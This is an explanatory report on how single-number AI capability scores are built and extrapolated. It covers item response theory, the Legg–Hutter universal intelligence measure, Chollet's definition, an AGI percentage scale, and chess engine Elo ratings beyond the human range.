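# Single-number measures of AI capability and their extrapolation beyond the observed range

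## How one number can stand for capability, and three ways to extrapolate it

A capability score is one number meant to express how able an artificial intelligence (AI) system is across many tasks. It is roughly comparable to a chess player's rating or a person's IQ. Researchers compute such scores from test results and use them to rank systems, track progress over the years, and estimate how a system would do on tasks it has not yet attempted. Forecasters also extend the score's past rise into the future to estimate when AI systems will do the work of a programmer or a scientist. Their figures often lie well beyond the measured range.

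### Why people want one number

Single-number measures of capability are built from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and it usually yields a score between 0% and 100%. Weak and very weak systems both score near 0%, and strong and very strong systems both score near 100%. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out, a benchmark therefore separates systems only in the middle of its range.

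According to Epoch AI, a benchmark usually saturates in one to three years, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top systems' scores are within statistical noise of one another and near the ceiling. If the top scores cluster at 30%, progress has merely stagnated, and a better generation of systems may spread them out again. The paper rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, but its index measures only how close the top scores are to one another, so some of the 29 may be stuck well below the ceiling.

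A second problem is that different systems are tested on different benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 benchmarks across 61 reports that the major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled a table of results for 84 systems on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells, partly because developers often report newer systems on different benchmarks from older ones. Averaging the available results would give a misleadingly low score to any system whose developer reported mostly hard benchmarks.

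Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. In the 1950s, the search for a measure of achievement that did not depend on the particular questions led to item response theory (IRT), according to *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009). IRT is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Most capability scores now used for AI are IRT scores or closely related measures.

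### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions a score can support depend on its type of scale. The usual terms for these types come from the psychologist Stevens (1946). In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, he sorted scales by how far one can relabel the values and still use the scale for its purpose.

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that the first runner beat the second, but not by how much. Stevens's own example is the hardness of minerals. An ordinal scale keeps all its information under any monotone transformation, meaning a relabelling that preserves the order of the values but can change the gaps between them. For example, places 1, 2 and 3 could be relabelled 1, 10 and 500.

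On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers mean equal differences in the quantity measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the zero is a convention, and in Fahrenheit 68 is not twice 50. Length has a natural zero, which makes it a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in feet as well as in metres.

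Statisticians have disputed this scheme for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its later users, including designers of statistical software, ignore the old criticisms. The scheme is still useful for seeing how much a claim about capability scores assumes. "System A is more capable than system B" needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress was faster this year than last" compares two differences, so it needs an interval scale. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, which the IRT model below does not provide.

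### The basic IRT model

The version that most AI work starts from fits on one line:

P(success) = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the system and D is the difficulty of the task. α (alpha) is the task's discrimination, also called its slope, which is how steeply the expected result rises with capability. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A curve used this way is called a link function. When C equals D, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so a task's difficulty is the capability at which a system is expected to get half marks.

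In a school exam, each question has its own D, and P is the probability of answering it correctly. AI researchers often treat a whole benchmark as one question and read P as the expected share of marks. *Artificiality's First Exam*, a 2026 paper on measuring AI systems beyond the human range, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks this way.

C, D and α are latent variables, which means that an analyst infers them from the pattern of test results instead of observing them directly. A computer estimates all of them at once by searching for the values that best fit the results. Overlap between tests puts the estimates on one scale. Suppose systems A and B took one benchmark, and B and a third system took another. B's two results connect the difficulties of the two benchmarks, so A and the third system can be compared even though they never took the same test. This method depends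 on several assumptions, and *The Bit Scale* (Wallmark and Wiberg, 2025) lists the usual ones: a single trait lies behind all the results, success becomes more likely as that trait increases, and, once the trait is known, the result on one question gives no further information about the result on another.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so it does not determine the zero of the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. The formula does not determine the unit either, since multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing every α by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the standard conclusion that the analyst has to fix both by convention. Epoch AI does this for its index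 by setting two AI systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale.

So far this looks like an interval scale, with a free zero and a free unit. But the freedom goes further. Replace each capability C by K = e^C and each difficulty D by H = e^D. With α = 1, the formula becomes

P(success) = K/(K + H)

which gives exactly the same predictions for every system on every task. Three systems at C = 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced. On the new scale they stand at 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the second gap is more than seven times the first. No set of test results could show that one spacing is right and the other wrong, because both fit equally well. Wallmark and Wiberg accordingly call the ability scale "fundamentally ordinal".

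According to Ballou, some specialists in educational testing think IRT scores are interval measures, some think they are only ordinal, and others think the question has no answer because there is no single quantity to measure. The best argument for the interval view starts from a pattern in test results. If a given increase in ability always offsets the same increase in difficulty, whichever test-takers and questions one picks, and some further strict conditions hold, then the scale on which difficulty is subtracted from ability is unique except for its zero and unit. Ballou accepts the mathematics but thinks the conditions are hard to verify. Even where they hold, equal steps on the scale are equal in their effect on test results, which may not be the kind of equality a forecaster has in mind.

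### Two benchmarks and a few systems

Take two benchmarks, both with α = 1, an easier one at difficulty 0 and a harder one at difficulty 4. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Capability of the system | Easier benchmark (D = 0) | Harder benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.8% |

The system at 2 is easy to place because both results are informative and they agree. The systems at 3 and 5 are two units apart, and their scores on the harder benchmark differ by 46 percentage points. The systems at 8 and 10 are also two units apart, but their scores differ by about 1.5 points on the harder benchmark and a few hundredths of a point on the easier one.

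A gap of 1.5 points is easily obscured. On a test of 100 questions, the system at 8 would miss about two and the system at 10 would usually miss none. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3 questions in every 100, spread evenly over the test, so correct answers to those questions earn nothing. The two scores drop to about 95.3% and 96.8%. An analyst who trusts the key and solves the formula for C gets 7.0 and 7.4, a gap of 0.4 instead of 2, and no system could come out above about 7.5. The same faulty key has almost no effect in the middle of the range, where the gap between the systems at 3 and 5 shrinks only from 2 to 1.93.

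A benchmark can have errors in far more than three per cent of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Physics benchmarks have had similar trouble. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam after experts corrected the marking and dropped flawed questions, though the higher score is on a smaller set of questions.

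If a system gets everything right, raising C always makes its results a little more probable, so the best-fitting capability is infinite. Any finite estimate for such a system depends on an extra assumption, such as a prior guess about how capable systems can be. Ballou notes that IRT's main advantage, that a score does not depend on how hard the test was, holds only if the test-taker got at least one question right and at least one wrong.

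A shallower benchmark would help somewhat. With difficulty 4 and α = 0.5, the systems at 8 and 10 would score 88% and 95%, a gap of seven points. But the systems in the middle, at 3 and 5, would score 38% and 62%, closer together than before.

### Scale, trend and mapping extrapolation

Extrapolation means extending a pattern beyond the data that support it. People extrapolate capability scores in three ways, often within one forecast, and checking each one requires different data.

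Scale extrapolation means assigning scores to systems too capable for the available tests to distinguish. An example would be publishing scores of 8 and 10 for the two strongest systems in the table based only on those two benchmarks. The remedy is a harder test. On a third benchmark at difficulty 9, again with α = 1, the two systems would score 27% and 73%, so telling them apart would no longer depend on the third decimal place.

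But the old and new tests must overlap to establish that the new benchmark sits at 9. A system at 6.5 would score about 92% on the harder old benchmark and 8% on the new one, which is just enough to link the two. Several such systems, with a checked answer key for both tests, would link them more reliably. Without such systems, the new benchmark can still rank the two strongest systems and measure the distance between them, but not their distance from everything that came before.

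Trend extrapolation predicts future scores by extending the past trend over time or computing power. If the best system's score was 0 two years ago, 2 last year and 4 now, a forecaster might predict 6 for next year. Epoch AI calls a projection of this sort from its own scores a "naive forecast".

The choice of scale affects the forecast. On the K scale the same three systems score 1, 7.4 and 54.6, so a forecaster who expects next year's gain to equal the latest one predicts about 102, which is 4.6 on the C scale. That forecaster expects next year's best system to score 65% on the harder benchmark, while one who applies the same rule to the same data on the C scale expects 88%. Converting the scores to another scale does not change a forecast if the forecaster converts the whole curve as well. These two forecasts differ because the forecasters drew straight lines on different scales.

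Checking a trend extrapolation requires comparing a forecast written down beforehand with later scores from tests that still separate the systems. As a weaker check that can be done immediately, one can fit the line to only the early years and see how well it predicts the later ones. For a trend over computing power, the forecast should be compared with the scores of systems trained with more computing power than any in the original fit. In either case, a large number of systems can create false confidence, because a hundred systems released over three years still cover only three years of the trend.

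Mapping extrapolation applies a fitted relationship between the score and another outcome to scores where that relationship has never been observed. Among children, for example, height predicts vocabulary fairly well, but nobody would use the fitted line to estimate the vocabulary of a very tall adult. In AI, the research organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Applying that rule to a hypothetical system 50 points above the highest-scoring system in the comparison gives ten doublings, or a time horizon about a thousand times as long.

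Only systems with high scores and a measured outcome can test such a figure. For the time horizon, that means running those systems on tasks long enough for them to fail some. It would also help to compare systems that have the same score but different strengths, such as one strong in mathematics and another in programming. If their outcomes differ widely, the link between score and outcome depended on the mix of skills that past systems happened to have, and it could fail for a system with a new mix, even at scores well inside the old range.

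A forecast that AI systems will do a month of programming work unaided by a given year usually depends on two extrapolations. A trend extrapolation predicts the score for that year, and a mapping extrapolation converts the score into months of work. If the systems of that year have saturated the tests, the score itself will be a scale extrapolation. Checking one of these steps doesn't check the others. The score could rise as predicted and the date could still be wrong by years, because the relationship between score and work had changed.

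## Universal intelligence: a definition from theory and its dependence on weights

A score built from test results can only be as good as the choice of tests. One way around this is to define general capability first and work out how to measure it later. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that phrase into a formula.

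Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence because they thought a relative one, such as IQ, would work badly for machines. IQ only places a person relative to other people, whereas machines' abilities can differ by many orders of magnitude and change as technology advances.

### The formula, term by term

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, whether a program or a person. An environment μ receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, getting a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time.

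V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the rewards in an endless game must shrink over time. This limit removes the need for a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones.

E contains every environment of this kind that a computer program can describe. The environment can involve chance, because the program only has to specify the probabilities.

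K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

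The environments need unequal weights because E is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. IQ tests reward a preference for simplicity by marking 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

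Complexity here is different from difficulty in the IRT sense. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy.

The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than either. A version that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, since it can learn, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed and the 2^(−K) weights, scores highest.

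Legg and Hutter do not know where people would score on this scale. The human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they raise the possibility that a person would not score much above some learning algorithms. That possibility casts doubt on using the scale to identify "human-level" AI.

The measure avoids one problem with IRT scores, which is that test results don't determine their spacing. A gap of 0.1 in Υ always means 0.1 more weighted reward, but only because the definition includes how much reward each environment gives.

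### Why nobody can compute it

K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, cannot be computed in general. Running every program, starting with the shortest, fails because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. A researcher may keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment without being able to confirm, in general, that the latest is the shortest. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

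Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness, which also has a precise definition that no finite set of tests can fully check. They suggest estimating Υ from a sample of environments. Generating a program by coin flips, one bit at a time, produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so short programs turn up more often and no separate weighting is needed.

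Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried this with randomly sampled programs and got a sensible ranking of several learning algorithms. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related test that, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), generates interactive environments automatically and can accommodate agents of very different speeds and levels. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) covers prototypes meant for both people and algorithms.

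All such estimates depend on the language in which the sampled programs are written, and Legg and Veness tried only one.

### How one bit can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A few bits are enough to describe chess in a language with a built-in command for it. In this theory, the language is called the reference machine. Formally, it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

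By a standard result, changing machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length. For measuring complexity, this constant matters little when descriptions are long. But the weights in Υ are powers of two, so a 20-bit difference in K can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

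A much smaller difference can be enough. Suppose two agents face three types of task, with these expected rewards:

| | Mathematical proofs | Programming | Customer enquiries | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 25/25/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.575 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.675 |

A is ahead with equal weights. A company whose staff spend half their time on customer enquiries might reasonably use the weights in the last column, which put B ahead. If proofs and programming share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once enquiries count for more than 37.5%, and equal weighting already gives them 33.3%.

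The same reversal can happen in Legg and Hutter's formula. If the shortest descriptions of the three task types are equally long, the weights are equal and A scores higher. In a language where the description of customer enquiries is one bit shorter, that task type counts double, so the weights become 25/25/50 and B scores higher.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine, which sets the weights, can push AIXI's score close to zero. For AIXI built with any reference machine, one can define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The paper also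 proves that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

The second proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a favoured policy but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. An AIXI that initially gives this environment a high enough weight will follow the policy as long as the rewards are tolerably high, so it never collects the evidence that deviating is safe. Prediction does not have this problem, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), because a pure predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed. A bad choice of machine therefore causes only a limited number of extra errors.

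Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". That is a little strong as a practical verdict, because the machines they use are contrived, and they call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would hardly matter for highly intelligent agents, but they did not prove this, and nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One attempt tried to average over all machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but no stable average exists. Another option is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but the standard machine must still be chosen.

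### Counting every problem equally

Counting every environment equally, to avoid the trouble that weights cause, is impossible when there are infinitely many environments. It is possible with a finite set, but if the set is complete, every agent gets the same score.

Suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences. After 00, the full sequence is either 000 or 001, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Every prediction rule therefore gets four of the eight right, and a rule that looks for patterns does no better than one that always bets against them. The same holds at every step of longer sequences. Mathematicians call results like this no-free-lunch theorems.

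Leike and Hutter prove a related result that doesn't involve weights. If A had been ahead on all three task types in the table above, no weighting could have put B first. But no agent is ahead of another in every computable environment. Given any two agents that behave differently, one can build an environment that runs until their behavior first differs, then rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing.

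The usual reply is that the real world does not contain all problems in equal proportion. Most possible long sequences have no pattern, but real events often do. Bridges that stood yesterday usually stand today, for example, so an agent that exploits patterns does better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues against AIXI that a passenger should prefer Google's driving system because that system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, although AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving.

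This reply is right, and it is enough to defend the idea of a useful ranking, but it does not determine the weights. Tasks in the same world could be weighted by the hours people spend on them, the wages people earn from them, or their importance to scientific research. The weights can also change over time. If AI systems take over customer enquiries, people will spend fewer hours on them, so weighting by hours will give these tasks less weight even though the systems' ability to handle them has stayed the same.

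### Chollet's definition: skill relative to experience

Υ measures how well an agent performs, regardless of how much training or built-in knowledge it needed. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this kind of measure fails to capture intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that the resulting system may be unable to handle anything new. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

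*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as the ratio of the speed at which a system acquires skills to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5,000, the first has used its experience a hundred times as efficiently.

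The comparison is harder when the faster system began with more knowledge, because it then requires a common unit for knowledge and rounds of play. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory, the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, so the exact values are again uncomputable and depend on a reference machine. Chollet acknowledges that the scope of tasks is also a choice, and he recommends a human scope and human-like starting knowledge for general AI.

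Chollet's ideas led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and goals of small interactive worlds without instructions. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is evidence of efficient learning within the game, but the action count leaves out everything that went into training the system, which Chollet's ratio is supposed to include.

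GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Which score describes the system depends on whether the preserved reasoning counts as part of it or as outside help.

Efficiency may be the wrong quantity for forecasting. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency. A system that needed a vast amount of training to become a good programmer can still program well, and an employer has little reason to care how it learned.

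### A percentage for AGI

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten domains counts for 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

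| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

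The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for only these two systems. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still takes its figures from the original table. So the 57% score is for a system released in August 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that basing the domains on an existing theory prevents a system from passing by excelling on a favourable subset, because psychologists defined the structure beforehand. But the theory does not specify the tests or the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities on the psychologists' list, such as movement and touch, so a system with no body could score 100%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor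 ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor ability would score 50%.

Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing when a machine takes them, which is a problem of construct validity (whether a measure captures what its users take it to measure). *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* cites simple programs, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that did about as well as people on standard IQ tests. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this problem by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions that a system may have seen in training. The drawback is that different graders can arrive at different scores.

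Adding up the domain scores is another choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a plain average. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts up.

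The choice affects forecasts. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report an estimate by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, that a publicly released system has a 50% chance of scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote, in a note on a repost of the essay, that newer models had strengthened this view. A straight line through the two published totals reaches 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's 50% date. But a system with no long-term memory storage cannot score above 90%, and both systems in the table scored zero in that domain. The line contains no information about this domain, which has to improve for a system to reach 95%. The essay's estimate rests on a separate judgment about each domain, and Khoja and Hiscott expect this one to need a breakthrough.

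### What a single-number definition has to fix

Υ, Chollet's ratio and the AGI percentage all depend on choices that testing cannot settle. Someone has to choose the tasks, define success on each, set the weights, and decide how to combine the results, since an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean can give the same system very different scores. Someone also has to decide what belongs to the system under test, including whether to count its tools and stored memory, and whether its training counts against it.

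Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting of those domains could put GPT-4 ahead. Such cases are common if, as later evidence in this report suggests, systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The measured pace of progress, and any forecast that extends it, depends much more on the weights. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rises from 0% to 70% if all the weight is on reasoning, but stays at 30% if it is all on speed. Less extreme choices also matter. Leaving out vision and hearing raises GPT-4's score from 27% to 34% and GPT-5's from 57% to 59%, which cuts the gain from 30 points to 25.

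## Chess ratings: a scale extended far past the best humans

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs, known as engines, have improved a great deal since. Their ratings extend the scale that human players already used. In December 2026 the highest-rated human was Magnus Carlsen, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), which reports figures from the International Chess Federation (FIDE). Engine testers publish ratings of around 3900 for the strongest programs.

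### The formula and the odds behind it

These are all Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing, and the ratings predict a player's average score against a given opponent:

Expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player's expected score depends on their rating minus their opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the expected score is 50%. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. After each game, FIDE changes a top player's rating by ten times the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player rated 2804 who draws with one rated 2604 scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.76, and so loses 2.6 points.

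Elo's formula is the logistic curve from IRT in different units, with an opponent in place of a question. It also follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength s and sets A's chance of beating B at s_A/(s_A + s_B), or equivalently 1/(1 + s_B/s_A). Substituting 10^(rating/400) for each strength gives Elo's formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap is A's rating minus B's.

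Leaving draws aside, the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. A player of strength 6 beats one of strength 2 three times for every loss. Strength has a true zero, the strength of a player who loses to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent, so strengths form a ratio scale. Ratings are the logarithms of strengths and have no natural zero. Carlsen's rating is twice that of a player at 1402, but his odds of beating that player are about 3,200 to 1 under the formula.

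### Measuring a gap of 1,000 points

A gap of 1,000 points means odds of 316 to 1, so the weaker side should get about 0.3% of the points, or three points in a match of 1,000 games. If it happened to score six, the formula would give a gap of about 890, and if it scored only one, a gap of 1,200. If it scored none, the results would set no upper limit on the gap, just as a perfect test score sets no upper limit on a system's ability. At a gap of 2,000 points, the weaker side would need about 100,000 games to earn one point.

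Testers avoid this problem by adding intermediate opponents. Three engines with ratings evenly spaced between the two players' make a chain of four matches, each with a gap of 250 rating points. The weaker side in each match should score 19% of the game points, and 1,000 games per match measure the gap with a standard error of about 14 rating points. The four gaps add up to 1,000 rating points, with a standard error of about 28.

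Real rating lists estimate all the ratings together, using matches between many different pairs of players. The volunteer testing group CCRL (2026) computed its May list for fast games from 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs. Version 17.1 of the free engine Stockfish had the highest rating, 3792.

More games shrink the random error, but a chain of matches is accurate only if the odds also multiply from one match to the next. Suppose A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1, so the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1, or a score of 90%, for A against C. If A actually scores 80%, the order of the three players is still clear, but C is 241 points behind A based on their own match and 382 points behind based on the matches with B. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo can fail even in simple games with a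 consistent order of strength, because it assumes that advantages add up. A tester can check this assumption directly for engines 400 points apart, but hardly when the gap is 2,000 points.

Sometimes players cannot be ranked in a consistent order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites examples among Go programs and in the records of human chess. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional, by using a weakness that another program had found. Yet professionals would beat Pelrine, and KataGo would beat the professionals.

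When wins run in a cycle, a player's rating depends on who else is on the list. If three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating. If a second scissors player joins, rock has one more opponent it can beat, and its rating rises to about 180 points above paper's, even though paper still wins every game against rock. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* describes more generally how near-copies of one competitor can distort the ratings of the rest.

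### Human and engine ratings are only loosely connected

Chess engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and humans by playing other humans. As with IRT scores, only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the overall level of an engine rating list is a convention unless enough games against humans tie it to the human scale. Engines and humans have played few serious games against each other for years.

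Stefan Pohl, who tests each new version of Stockfish, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates the other engines relative to it. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, warns that superhuman engines have no "realistic" human Elo, and calls the unit Celo, for computer Elo. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Graham Banks of CCRL reports two further lists, for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares.

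| List | Leader | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, December 2026 | Magnus Carlsen | 2804 | ChessBase |
| Engines, fast games, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | CCRL |
| Stockfish versions and relatives, December 2026 | Stockfish, build of 22 November | 3920 | Pohl |
| Engines, Chess324 variant, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 | Banks |
| Engines, Fischer Random variant, September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | Banks |

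Stockfish 18 is rated 3829 on one of the variant lists and 4093 on the other. Readers can't infer much from that 264-point difference, or from the 1,116-point gap between Carlsen and the best Stockfish build.

A rating point may also differ in size between the two pools. A contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* uses the rule of thumb that a FIDE rating is 0.70 times the CCRL rating plus 840. By that rule, the two scales agree at 2800, but an engine 1,000 points higher on CCRL's scale is only 700 points higher on FIDE's. Against a player rated 2800, the engine would then be favored 56 to 1 instead of 316 to 1. The same contributor calls it useless to extrapolate beyond the data behind such comparisons, and today's engines are rated far above the range of that data.

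The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman notes in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that the engine rating list CCRL and a rival list agree at around 3500 but differ by some 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He blames the programs that compute the ratings.

A handicap could link the human and engine pools better, since an engine with very little time per move might lose some games to a grandmaster. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11 would be on par with the human champion if the champion had 1,000 times as long, but no match backed this up. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tries to link the pools through engine-based bots that play on the public site Lichess.

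### Draws and the ceiling of perfect play

Top engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 rating points. If it wins 1% and draws the rest, the lead is 3.5 points, however good the winning moves were.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, which would put a ceiling on ratings. An engine that drew 95 games in 100 against a perfect opponent and lost five would be rated 17 points below that opponent. The forum contributor Kai Laskos once guessed that the engine Komodo would draw every game against itself at 3700–3800 on CCRL's scale and would then gain nothing from more time, but he later withdrew some of the general statements behind this guess. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. In the board game Hex, however, the program MoHex plays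 perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine, so *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could set perfect play at zero and rate everything else relative to it.

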